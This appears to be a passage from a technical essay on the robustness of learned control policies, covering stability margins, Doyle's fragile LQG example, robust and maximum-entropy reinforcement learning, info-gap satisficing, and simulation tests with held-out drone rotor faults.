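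For the loop above, α is 0.46. This guarantees stability for any gain from 0.63 to 1.59 with no phase change, or any phase shift up to 25.8° with no gain change. These ranges are narrower than the classical ones, but the guarantee also covers every combination of gain and phase change inside the disk. A combination on the edge of the disk, f = 1.128 − 0.483j, destabilises the loop with a gain increase of 23% and a phase lag of 23°. The classical margins of 3.6 in gain and 29.1° in phase don't show that such a modest increase in gain matters. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins* analyses the same loop and shows that if the phase may vary by about 17°, the safe range of gain shrinks from ±4 dB to ±3 dB.

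Machines with several actuators have a similar problem. In a simplified model of a spinning satellite, Seiler and colleagues found that each of the two inputs on its own had an unlimited upper gain margin and a phase margin of 90°, but the satellite became unstable if one input was 10% weaker and the other 10% stronger. A disk margin calculated for both inputs together shows this weakness because it guarantees stability only for gains between 0.905 and 1.105. A test programme that weakened one rotor at a time could miss this kind of fragility.

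### Doyle's example

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins. In a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the machine is linear, the controller minimises a sum of squared errors and squared commands, and the noise follows a Gaussian distribution. Theory gives the exact optimal controller for such a problem. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements and a model, and a regulator multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the command.

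*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) turns Doyle's example into a reinforcement-learning problem. The machine has two state variables and is unstable without control. The controller receives a noisy measurement of only the first variable, ten times a second. The reward is the negative of the LQG cost, so a learning algorithm that fully maximises it will find the LQG controller.

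Their policy was a small linear controller with memory and four adjustable parameters. The search started from 30,000 random settings and took 100 steps uphill in reward from each. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

| Controller | Stable range of gain | Phase margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary requirement | 0.5 to 2 | 45° | – |
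| Optimal LQG controller | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° | 137,300 |
| Best policy found by search | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° | 148,800 |

The learned policy's objective value is 8.3% worse than the optimum and its stability margins are somewhat wider than the optimal controller's, but both controllers would be useless on a real machine. If the actuator were a propeller, whose thrust is proportional to air density, cooling the air by a quarter of a degree Celsius would destabilise the optimal controller. The reward did not reflect this sensitivity because every training run used the nominal gain.

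Venkataraman and Seiler report that the margins in this example shrink as the random disturbances acting on the machine grow, and also as errors are penalised more heavily. These disturbances push the machine around but do not change how it responds to commands, so the best controller for them is more aggressive and depends more heavily on the model. Training a drone in stronger gusts therefore does not replace training it with motors of varying strength.

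The example is extreme, but the same thing happened in their simplified model of a flexible aircraft. In 25 searches, the learned policies had control costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. Their disk margins, expressed as the factor by which the gain can safely rise or fall, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. Policies with similar costs thus differed greatly in robustness, and even the most robust had a guaranteed margin of only 2.3 dB.

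*React to Surprises* (2025) used Doyle's problem to test deep reinforcement learning, and noted that optimal and unstable policies can have very similar parameters. Some of its policies performed well over the short runs used in training but were unstable in longer ones. Another design, which builds stability into the structure of the policy, avoided this and performed almost optimally. But its guarantee of stability covers only the modelled machine, so it does not ensure a stability margin. Since the optimal controller for this problem is so fragile, a policy that comes close to it is presumably fragile too.

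### Full and partial observation

The fragility comes from having to estimate the state. Doyle's problem is simplest in continuous time, where the regulator multiplies each estimated variable by k = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter multiplies each measurement error by h = 2 + √(4 + w). Here q is the penalty on errors and w is the strength of the disturbances. Suppose the actuator's true gain is m, while the filter's model assumes 1. Stability then requires both

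1 + (1 − m)hk > 0 and h + k − 4 + 2(m − 1)hk > 0.

The first condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(hk). When q and w are both 1,000, h and k are both about 33.7, so m must be below 1.0009, and the second condition requires it to be above 0.972. The filter predicts the effect of each command with the wrong gain, and the error m − 1 enters the loop multiplied by both h and k. Even as q and w approach zero, h and k fall only to 4, which still limits m to between 0.875 and 1.0625.

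If sensors measure both variables exactly, there is no filter and h disappears. The loop is then stable whenever the polynomial s² + (mk − 2)s + 1 has positive coefficients, which requires only m > 2/k. With the same penalty, the loop stays stable if the actuator loses 94% of its strength or becomes stronger by any amount.

Optimal full-state regulators have this robustness in general. It follows from an inequality that Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit Kalman with proving. For a single actuator, the inequality is |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L never comes within a distance of 1 from the critical point −1. Multiplying the gain by g can destabilise the loop only if L passes through −1/g, which is closer than 1 to −1 whenever g is greater than ½. A phase shift of φ can destabilise it only if L passes through a point at a distance of 2 sin(φ/2)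 from −1, which is less than 1 whenever φ is below 60°. The loop therefore stays stable if the actuator loses up to half its strength or gains any amount, or if the phase shifts by up to 60°. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, gives the same figures and adds that controllers working in discrete time steps approach them as the sampling rate rises.

Learned policies act in discrete steps, and the guarantee fails at slow update rates. With full observation and ten updates a second, the regulator gains that Venkataraman and Seiler list keep the machine stable for m between about 0.19 and 1.35. This range is far wider than the LQG controller's, but its upper limit is short of 6 dB. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a fully observed discrete-time example whose upper margin can be made arbitrarily small.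 Deviations in that example double at every step, so the controller is acting very slowly for such an unstable machine.

Even a controller that observes the full state may tolerate only short delays. In the continuous version of Doyle's problem with q = 1,000, the fully observed loop has a phase margin of 87°, but it reacts so fast that a 45-millisecond delay uses up the whole margin.

Robots rarely observe everything that matters. The quadrotor policy of Zhou and colleagues, for example, has to infer the strength of its rotors from its flight history, much as a filter would. But a neural network can respond to a changed gain in ways that a fixed linear filter cannot, and the size of the policy's margins cannot be determined from the LQG results.

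### Perturbing the command during training

Control theory offers several ways to restore the lost margins, but most need an explicit model. Venkataraman and Seiler propose a method that works with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each training run, the simulator multiplies the policy's command by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. A policy that becomes unstable at some of these gains accumulates very large penalties, so the search moves away from it. With several actuators, each gets an independent δ.

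The tests on Doyle's problem used values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 searches at each value. Both the disk margin and the cost rose as b increased. The same trade-off appeared in the aircraft model, with 25 searches at each value. Designers can use b to choose how much performance to give up for robustness, but the method does not guarantee any particular margin in advance.

The method is a form of domain randomisation with a single parameter. Training varied only the gain, but the disk margin also accounts for phase shifts. Training with weak and strong actuators therefore gave the policies some protection against delay, which training had not included. This matters for safety surplus because it is evidence that robustness to one kind of change can carry over to another, although the policies were small and linear and the two kinds of change are closely related.

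The perturbations also went in both directions. The quadrotor's training included only losses of thrust, so the policy got no practice with a rotor stronger than expected. In Doyle's example, the optimal controller has almost no margin on the upper side.

### Fragile systems and the need for data

A learner might hope to avoid fragility by collecting so much data that the model is nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues calculated how much data this takes. A learner receives N recorded runs of a linear machine with an unknown parameter and must produce a linear controller. Once N is large enough, the expected excess cost over the optimal controller, for the worst machine close to the one under study, is at least

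H / (4FN).

H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for a slightly wrong parameter, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one run gives about the parameter. The bound holds for every learning algorithm, so giving the policy a longer history of observations cannot bring the excess cost below it. Estimating the parameter and then designing the optimal controller for that estimate achieves an excess cost of twice the bound when N is large.

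In their version of Doyle's problem, one number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on commands. As σ falls, H grows like 2048/σ^(3/2) while F approaches a constant, so reducing σ to a hundredth of its value multiplies the required number of runs by a thousand. A better sensor makes the learning problem harder here because, together with a smaller penalty on commands, it leads to a more aggressive optimal controller. That controller's performance figure approaches a constant, so the problem can't be detected from that figure alone. With full observation, H grows only like 9/√σ, and the same change in σ raises it tenfold. A machine that is stable without control can also be fragile. In one such case H grows like 1/σ^(3/2), though with a much smaller constant than in Doyle's problem.

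Other systems are hard to learn for different reasons. A *non-minimum-phase* system often moves the wrong way first, as when an aircraft sinks before it rises in response to a step command for more height. In one such example, halving the parameter that separates the system's troublesome zero from its poles multiplies the data needed by at least 16. In another, changing the sensor makes both the controller more sensitive to errors and the data less informative.

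Earlier experiments are consistent with this. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) trained controllers to balance a pole on a simulated cart, varying the point the camera fixed on and the noise in its images. According to Lee and colleagues, the results show that systems predicted to be fragile by robust control theory need many more samples.

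Simulation makes it easy to generate data, but running a simulator for longer does not correct a wrong equation in it. If the learner's model has an error of size ε in the actuator's effect on the machine, the excess cost in the Doyle-type example is about ε²H, and more data does not reduce it. This excess cost grows without limit as σ shrinks.

Lee and colleagues describe the Doyle-type example as contrived, with no immediate physical application, although similar sensitivity occurs in machines that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Their theorem does not cover controllers that adapt during operation. They note that designing for more noise than is present can restore robustness, but makes performance worse once data are plentiful.

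### Neural networks with certified margins

Designers can also make the margin a condition of training. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that US aviation regulations include gain and phase margins, which makes it hard to use an ordinary neural network in an aircraft. Their method alternates between a reinforcement-learning step, which changes the network to raise the reward, and a check that the network still has the required disk margin. If the network fails the check, the method replaces it with a nearby one that passes.

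The check searches for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from equilibrium that never increases under any allowed perturbation. Because the network's activation functions are nonlinear, the method replaces them with bounds that require the output for an input v to lie between 0 and v. Any network that passes with these bounds is safe with the real functions, but the method will also reject some safe networks.

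The method was tested in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees margins of 3 dB in gain and 20° in phase. Out of a maximum possible reward of 4,000, two networks trained without the requirement reached about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same certificate about 1,500. The guarantee therefore reduced the networks' reward by about a quarter, but the certified network still scored about 50% higher than the linear controller.

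These results depend on strong assumptions. The basic method requires a linear model of the machine, with extensions to certain nonlinearities. In the cart experiment, the certificate applied to a model with a rigid rod, but training and testing used a flexible one, so the certificate covers bending only to the extent that bending acts like one of the allowed perturbations. The network had only 16 activation functions, and the guaranteed margin was about half the customary requirement.

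*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) removed the need for a linear model. During training, an algorithm searches for states and perturbations that violate the stability condition, and the network learns from these counterexamples. After training, a separate program proves the condition for every state in a region by dividing the region into pieces and bounding the result on each.

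Their test case was a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright, with a torque limit barely above what was needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The certificate held for errors of up to 25% in the motor's gain, in either direction, even if the error changed from moment to moment. The certified region of angles and speeds had an area of 8.1 rad²/s, about ten times the area that an older method could certify. Training and proof took 115 minutes, compared with about two seconds for the older method. The certificate does not cover states outside the region, so it would no longer apply if a knock pushed the pendulum out of it.

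Testers can measure the margins of larger policies in simulation, even where they cannot prove them. They can multiply a policy's commands by a growing factor, or delay them by a growing time, until the simulated machine fails. They should also try both changes together, because a controller that tolerates each one alone may fail under a smaller combination of the two. Engineers use disk margins for the same reason.

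### Bode's integral and the limits of a margin

Designers cannot make a loop insensitive to everything. The sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency, so a magnitude below 1 means that feedback reduces the disturbance. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode found that if the machine and controller are each stable, and L falls off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω², then

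∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. Suppose it cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second, and the loop has no effect above 30. Feedback must then amplify disturbances by a factor of at least √10, or about 3.2, at some frequency between 10 and 30. At that frequency L comes within 0.32 of the critical point, so stronger disturbance rejection has reduced the margin. For an unstable machine the integral is positive (2π in Doyle's problem), so amplification outweighs reduction.

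The full-state regulator does not amplify disturbances at any frequency, which seems to contradict this law. It can do this because its L falls off only as 1/ω, which requires sensors and motors that keep responding at very high frequencies. Real sensors and motors do not, so a physical machine can only approach the regulator's guaranteed margins.

An optimiser can improve a controller's score by putting the amplification at frequencies where the simulator contains few disturbances, as in the highly optimised systems that Carlson and Doyle studied. A drone trained against slow gusts could shake badly when a damaged propeller vibrates at a higher frequency.

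A margin also applies only at the point in the loop where the engineer inserts the perturbation. Seiler and colleagues analysed an aircraft controller whose disk margin at the actuator guaranteed stability for gains in the range 0.44–2.26. When they allowed the aerodynamic force and turning moment to vary as well, the guaranteed range for each perturbation shrank to 0.65–1.54.

This limits how well a margin can protect against a new kind of event. A margin helps if the event acts on the loop like a change of gain or a delay. For example, the Ingenuity helicopter's margin for timing errors could cover a mistimed image even though nobody had foreseen the cause. But a sensor installed upside down reverses the sign of its signal, which is a phase shift of 180° and far outside any customary margin. A gain margin also does not help when the motors lack thrust, because the usual calculation assumes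 that they can deliver whatever the controller commands. A stuck joint changes the equations of motion, so engineers would have to recalculate the margins for the damaged machine.

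## What training against a bounded set of disturbances guarantees

A stability margin protects against changes in a loop's gain and timing. To cover other changes, such as a stuck joint or a heavier load, designers can define a set of possible versions of the machine and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. This gives a firm guarantee, but only for the versions in the set.

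### The worst case and the average

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states the problem for a machine that moves between a finite number of states. The transition probabilities P give the chance of each next state for every state and action. R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value and the discount factor γ is below 1. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every P that the designer considers plausible. The robust problem is then

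max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

Researchers often treat this *minimax* problem as a game. The designer chooses a policy, and an opponent called Nature chooses the P in the set that gives that policy its lowest return. If the solution's lowest return is 80, the policy gets at least 80 on every machine in the set, and no other policy can guarantee more. The designer does not need to know how likely each machine is.

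Domain randomisation instead maximises the average of R(π, P) over the machines it draws. If the simulator draws thrust losses evenly between 0 and 50%, a policy that crashes at every loss above 49% fails in only 2% of runs. Its average return may still be good if the penalty for crashing is small, but its worst-case return is that of a crash. Flying an intact drone faster does not raise the minimax objective, so a policy trained on that objective may fly every drone as slowly as the weakest one requires.

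Memory can reduce this loss. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, without information about which is which. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random each time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 if γ is 0.9. With memory, it can use a simple form of online adaptation, choosing at random once and then repeating or switching depending on the result, which guarantees 4.29. Choosing the right action every time would give 4.74.

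Exact solutions are hard to compute for a general uncertainty set. They become practical if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. A rectangular set may include impossible machines, such as a drone with a rotor that is weak only during left turns, so the resulting policy can be too cautious. For neural networks, designers usually approximate the solution by training a second network as the controller's opponent. Researchers have also done this on a real robot.

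### Past the edge of the set

Neither objective includes machines outside the set or distribution. Two policies with the same returns for losses up to 50% therefore score equally, even if one crashes at 51% and the other at 70%. Training may favour the more fragile one, because holding thrust in reserve for larger losses reduces speed and adds no reward in training.

Grand-Clément proves that the return is a continuous function of P, so it cannot jump at the edge of the set, but it can fall very steeply. If rewards are at most r in size, and the next-state probabilities for each state and action change by at most ε in total, then the return of a memoryless policy changes by at most εr/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.99, this bound is 10,000εr. The return always lies between −100r and 100r, so it can never change by more than 200r, and the bound is useless once ε reaches 2%.

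A small physical change can also be a large change in P. In a machine without noise, a slight loss of thrust slightly changes the next state, so the probability of the original next state falls from 1 to 0.

Performance tends to fall gradually if a fault only slows the machine down, and abruptly if the fault crosses a threshold. The maximum balanced thrust of the 330 g quadrotor declines steadily with damage, but at a loss of about 71% the drone can no longer hover without spinning. Testers can miss such thresholds because errors grow slowly just past a stability limit, so a short test may end before the crash. Averaging results over many policies can also hide thresholds, because the average success rate declines smoothly if each policy fails suddenly but at a different severity.

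A policy that adapts can lose more performance than one that doesn't when a disturbance falls outside the uncertainty set. In the example with two actions, suppose the rewarding action changes after the first try, which the uncertainty set did not allow. The policy with memory then repeats the wrong action forever, and its expected return drops from 4.29 to 0.45. The policy that keeps choosing at random still gets 2.37.

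### Rewarding randomness

Training can also make a policy robust to disturbances that nobody specified. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied a common method that adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. The policy maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The entropy H measures how random the choice of action is. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, and ln n if it chooses evenly among n actions. The *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus.

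The connection to robustness is simplest when Nature can change the rewards. If a policy always takes the same action, Nature can concentrate on lowering that action's reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the worst-case return over a certain set of altered rewards equals the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1. In one of their examples, one action has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. On this objective, always taking the better action scores 2, choosing evenly scores 2.19, and the best policy, which takes the better action 73% of the time, scores 2.31.

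Their main theorem is about changes to the machine. Let p be the transition probabilities in training and p̃ those of an altered machine. The distance between them over a run is

d(p, p̃) = Σₜ log ∬ [ p(s′|sₜ, a) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a) ] da ds′.

The *robust set* contains every p̃ whose distance from p, averaged over the policy's runs in training, is at most ε. For a positive reward r and runs of T steps, the theorem states that

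min over p̃ in the set of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T × exp( J(π; p, r̄) ),

where J is the maximum-entropy objective and r̄ is a more pessimistic reward, equal to (log r)/T plus the entropy of the machine's next state. Raising J in training therefore raises a lower bound on performance for every machine in the robust set. When the number of actions is finite, ε is at least the policy's average entropy per step multiplied by T. A higher temperature makes the policy more random and so enlarges the set.

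The guarantee covers only disturbances within the set, though nobody has to name them in advance. Because the limit applies to an average, a disturbance can be large in a few states or small in many. The ratio p/p̃ becomes very large if something that was common in training becomes almost impossible. The set can therefore include more noise or a moderate constant push, but it probably excludes a dead rotor or jammed joint, because these faults prevent movements that were routine in training.

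The theorem guarantees performance on r only if the designer trains on r̄, which requires knowing how random the machine is in each state, unless that randomness is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus, and they do not know how their robust set relates to the sets control engineers normally use.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, with and without an entropy bonus, then searched for the displacement of the hole that made each policy perform worst. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked, and neither worked beyond that. The policy trained without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the other had learned many. In another task, the arm pushed a puck to a goal, and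 the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps. Only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

### Keeping safe actions available

Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee applies to the return, and a policy can have a good return but still crash sometimes. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied whether the same bonus also helps a policy avoid failure. They call a state *viable* if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but its state is no longer viable.

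In a state where n actions keep the machine viable, the entropy of a safe policy is at most ln n. In a grid world with four possible moves, a safe policy next to a cliff has only three to choose from, so its maximum entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The entropy bonus therefore rewards staying away from the cliff and from places that tend to lead there. This leaves the policy more room for error if something disturbs its actions.

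Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure makes the learned policy approximate the best safe one as closely as desired, even if the designer does not know which actions are safe. The learned policy's most likely action in each state is then safe. They tested in experiments whether this policy resists disturbances, but they did not prove that it does.

In one simulation, the policy had to lean a pendulum towards 40° from upright, but its motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there. Falling to 90° counted as failure. The researchers trained the policies without external noise. In testing, they used each policy's most likely action in each state and added a random number between −ε and ε to every command. Commands ranged from −2 to 2. They trained 25 policies at each temperature and tested each policy in 100 episodes per noise level. The table shows how often the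 policies avoided failure.

| Temperature α | No noise | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.6 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 95% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the policies could tolerate noise of up to 0.4 and still avoid failure in 95% of episodes. Raising the temperature to 0.9 increased that limit to 1.6, but the policies then kept the pendulum more upright, further from the target angle.

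The results were less regular for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, whose commands ranged from −1 to 1. With noise of up to 0.5, it avoided falling in 31% of episodes at a temperature of 0.1, 92% at 0.8 and 83% at 1.0. Results varied widely between training runs. The more robust policies hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures some stood still, which was safe but did not accomplish the task.

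This shows robustness beyond the training conditions, since the tests had much more external noise. However, the policies also took random actions during training, so their training included recovering from small errors in their own commands. Random noise tends to average out, whereas a weak rotor pushes the drone the same way at every step. The experiments therefore provide only limited evidence about motor faults, and none about mistimed sensors.

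### Fixing the performance and maximising the disturbance

Designers who don't know how large to make the uncertainty set can instead decide what performance is good enough, then look for the policy that maintains it under the largest disturbance. This is called *robust satisficing*. One version is info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for cases where nobody can say how wrong a model might be. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) explains that minimax analysis is about how bad the worst case is, whereas info-gap analysis is about how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable.

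The theory uses a family of nested sets U(h), which grow as the *horizon of uncertainty* h increases. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) defines robustness as the largest horizon at which the required performance still holds. For a policy π and a required return R*, this is

ĥ(π, R*) = max { h : R(π, P) ≥ R* for every P in U(h) }.

Suppose U(h) contains every thrust loss from 0 to h. Then ĥ is the loss up to which the policy always meets the requirement, and its safety surplus is

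ĥ(π, R*) − h_train,

where h_train is the training worst case. The word "every" matters here, because a policy that fails at some milder loss inside its training range has a negative surplus, however well it handles larger ones.

Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, write that for all such robustness functions, robustness falls as the requirement becomes stricter and reaches zero when the requirement equals the best performance the model predicts. For example, the more balanced thrust the 330 g quadrotor must produce, the less rotor loss it can tolerate, and if it must produce its full thrust, it can tolerate none. Ben-Haim (2022) applies the same idea to beams in the lecture *Safety Factors and Info-Gap Robustness* and concludes that a design with optimal performance has no robustness to uncertainty. A safety factor gives up some performance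 in exchange for robustness.

Another version of robust satisficing removes the edge of the set altogether. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes a model in which the designer chooses a target instead of the size of a set, and the model considers all probability distributions. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies this model to a seller's revenue. For a policy's return, the equivalent is to find the smallest k such that

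τ − E_P[R] ≤ k × Δ(P, P₀) for every distribution P,

where τ is the target, P₀ is the expected distribution of conditions and Δ is the distance between the two distributions. The number k measures *fragility*, the shortfall per unit of distance. If the target is 90 and k is 2 per percentage point of thrust loss, a drone that always has a 10% loss still earns at least 70 on average. The guarantee then weakens gradually and has no sudden end. However, a very costly crash requires a large k, which makes the guarantee weak.

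Satisficing and minimax are closely related mathematically. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, an info-gap solution is also a minimax solution for an uncertainty set with the right horizon. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that researchers can rewrite classical robust problems as a search for the largest uncertainty set over which the solution still meets a target. In practice, the designer specifies a performance target for satisficing and a set of disturbances for minimax. It may be easier to say that a delivery drone must complete its route within 20 minutes than to say how much thrust a rotor might lose.

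*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) calls info-gap theory a gross misapplication of an old model that measures stability near one estimate and does not suit very large errors. Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is useful when the maximum error is unknown, and that a large ĥ justifies confidence over a wide range. The dispute matters little for thrust loss, because testers can check the whole range from 0 to 100%. The criticism is more serious if the simulator is badly wrong, because even a policy that tolerates large changes to the simulated machine may fail on the real one.

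### What a surplus is worth

Suppose two drone policies are trained on thrust losses of up to 50%. Policy A earns 100 per episode and crashes if the loss exceeds 52%. Policy B flies more cautiously, earns 92 per episode and crashes if the loss exceeds 65%. A policy that crashes earns nothing for that episode and incurs a penalty of 10,000. The surplus, or margin beyond the 50% training limit, is 2 percentage points for A and 15 for B.

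| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst return for losses of 0 to 50% | 100 | 92 | A |
| Worst return for losses of 0 to 60% | −10,000 | 92 | B |
| Worst return for losses of 0 to 70% | −10,000 | −10,000 | Tie |
| Greatest loss at which it earns at least 90 | 52% | 65% | B |
| Greatest loss at which it earns at least 95 | 52% | Never earns 95 | A |

Domain randomisation over the training range would also select A, since A earns more in every training run. The minimax criterion selects B only if the set's upper limit is between 52% and 65%. If the limit is any higher, both policies crash in the worst case and the criterion can't distinguish between them.

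To compare average earnings, let q be the share of episodes with a loss between 52% and 65%, and ignore larger losses, which crash both policies. A earns 100(1 − q) − 10,000q on average, and B earns 92. B is therefore better if

q > 8 / 10,100 ≈ 0.08%,

or about one episode in 1,260. If 0.2% of episodes have such a loss, A earns only 79.8 on average. The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of a crash. It rises to 0.73% if a crash costs 1,000, and falls to 0.008% if it costs 100,000.

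By the rule of three, the operator would need almost 3,800 episodes without a loss in this range to be 95% confident that q is below the break-even point. A designer who lacks such a record has a good reason to choose B. The same calculation can favour A if, for example, crashes are cheap or rotors rarely weaken that much.

Ben-Haim argues that the more robust option is often also the one more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. That is true here for a target of 90, because B meets the target whenever A does and in some cases where A does not. No distribution of thrust losses can therefore make A more likely to meet it. For a target of 95, B can't be more likely to succeed than A, because B never reaches it.

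In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust satisficing implicitly relies on probabilities. They discuss it as a planning method for long-term policy, but the question also applies here. Paying 8 per episode for B makes financial sense only if severe losses are common enough, so a designer who chooses B for this reason has in effect judged that q is above 0.08%. They also question why a decision-maker should settle for "good enough" instead of optimising in a way that accounts for robustness. The break-even calculation is one way to do that, but it requires at least a rough estimate of q.

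### The Knightian objection

Robust methods require researchers to state in numbers how the dynamics, rewards or noise might change, and domain randomisation requires them to choose which variations matter. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this leaves out an important kind of danger, *Knightian uncertainty*, which roughly means unknown unknowns. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. The paper argues that reinforcement learning assumes a closed world, where deployment resembles training.

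In the minimax formula, every P in the uncertainty set describes transitions between the same listed states, so no set of thrust losses, however large, includes a mistimed image. Including every possible P would not help, because the worst P would make the drone crash under any policy, and all policies would then have the same worst-case return.

Lehman and colleagues add that optimising against known risks can increase unknown ones. They give the example of the 2007 subprime mortgage crisis, which resulted partly from models built on the assumption that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. Similarly, if hundreds of self-driving cars use the same policy and meet the same rare weather, they may all fail on the same day.

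One reply is that some preparations help even in situations nobody has thought of. Lehman and colleagues themselves point out that an aeroplane with spare fuel can cope with more unexpected events than one carrying just enough to reach its destination. Spare thrust has a similar effect, and the entropy bonus used by Massiani and colleagues encourages a policy to keep several safe actions available. But those actions are known to be safe only in the simulator, and a fault it doesn't model may make them unsafe.

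It also helps to define the uncertainty set by effects instead of causes, as a stability margin does. A policy that tolerates a 65% loss of thrust has some protection against causes of thrust loss that nobody listed. The break-even calculation can do the same by including an allowance for unknown causes in q. This argument seems strongest for a machine with few motors and sensors, because there are a limited number of ways to disturb its signals. It is weaker for a car in traffic, where an unfamiliar object may require an entirely different decision.

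Larger networks and more varied training may improve generalisation in practice, but the guarantee still covers only the set of disturbances in the formula. Lehman and colleagues accept that language models trained on very broad data handle many new situations well, and that the failures of current models keep changing. Their evidence of fragility dates from January 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since.

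One proposal is to learn from evolution, which keeps producing different organisms, of which those that cannot cope with events die out. Some organisms thrive even in habitats where they did not evolve, as European zebra mussels did when they spread rapidly through North America's Great Lakes. But evolution makes life as a whole more robust than any one species. Trilobites, for example, died out after more than 200 million years. A drone's passengers or owner need that particular drone to survive, so losing the unsuccessful designs is acceptable only in simulation or cheap tests. Operators could still apply part of the idea by running differently trained policies across a fleet, so that one unforeseen event is less likely to disable every machine.

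## Simulation experiments with faults held out of training

Robust training guarantees performance only inside the uncertainty set, so researchers have to test whether a policy still works outside it. Simulators make these tests easy to run. Researchers train the policy without a particular fault, then switch that fault on. The held-out fault stands in for one the designers never thought of, but imperfectly, because someone had to think of it and know how to simulate it.

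How much a success proves depends on how far the held-out fault departs from the trained ones.

| Departure from training | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| None | A rotor loses 45% of its thrust, after training on losses of 0 to 50% |
| Greater severity | The rotor loses 60%, after the same training |
| New time pattern | A rudder flutters, after training with rudders stuck in one position |
| New location | A robot arm's third joint locks, after training in which only other joints locked |
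| New kind | A joint has too much friction, after training only with locked joints |
| Any fault at all | A control surface jams, after training on an intact aircraft |

The order is only rough. For example, a policy may handle slight friction in a joint more easily than a more severe version of a fault it was trained on.

### Greater severity

Zhou and colleagues tested their drone policies on 100 random courses of five waypoints, with thrust losses of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60% on one rotor. They compared a nominal policy trained only on the intact drone, a randomised policy trained on losses of 0 to 50%, and their adaptive policy. They trained the adaptive policy with meta-learning, which uses many related tasks, here different rotor faults, to teach a policy to adjust to a new one. All three policies had the same reward and amount of training.

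The nominal policy completed 69% of the courses at a 30% loss, 11% at 45% and none at 60%. At every loss up to 45%, the randomised policy completed more than 96% and the adaptive policy completed nearly all, so tests that stopped there would have shown almost no difference between the two. At 60%, the randomised policy completed 31% and the adaptive policy over 70%, each with a standard error of about five percentage points over 100 courses. The drone had the same spare thrust with both policies, so the difference must come from the policies themselves.

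The adaptive policy infers the fault from *transitions*. Each transition records what the policy observed, what it commanded, the reward and what it observed next. A weak rotor changes how the drone responds to a command, so the same command leads to a different next observation. The encoder network turns each transition n into an estimate of the six numbers that represent the dynamics, with a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ² for each number. It then combines the estimates by multiplying their normal distributions, which gives

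1/σ² = Σₙ 1/σₙ² and μ = σ² Σₙ μₙ/σₙ².

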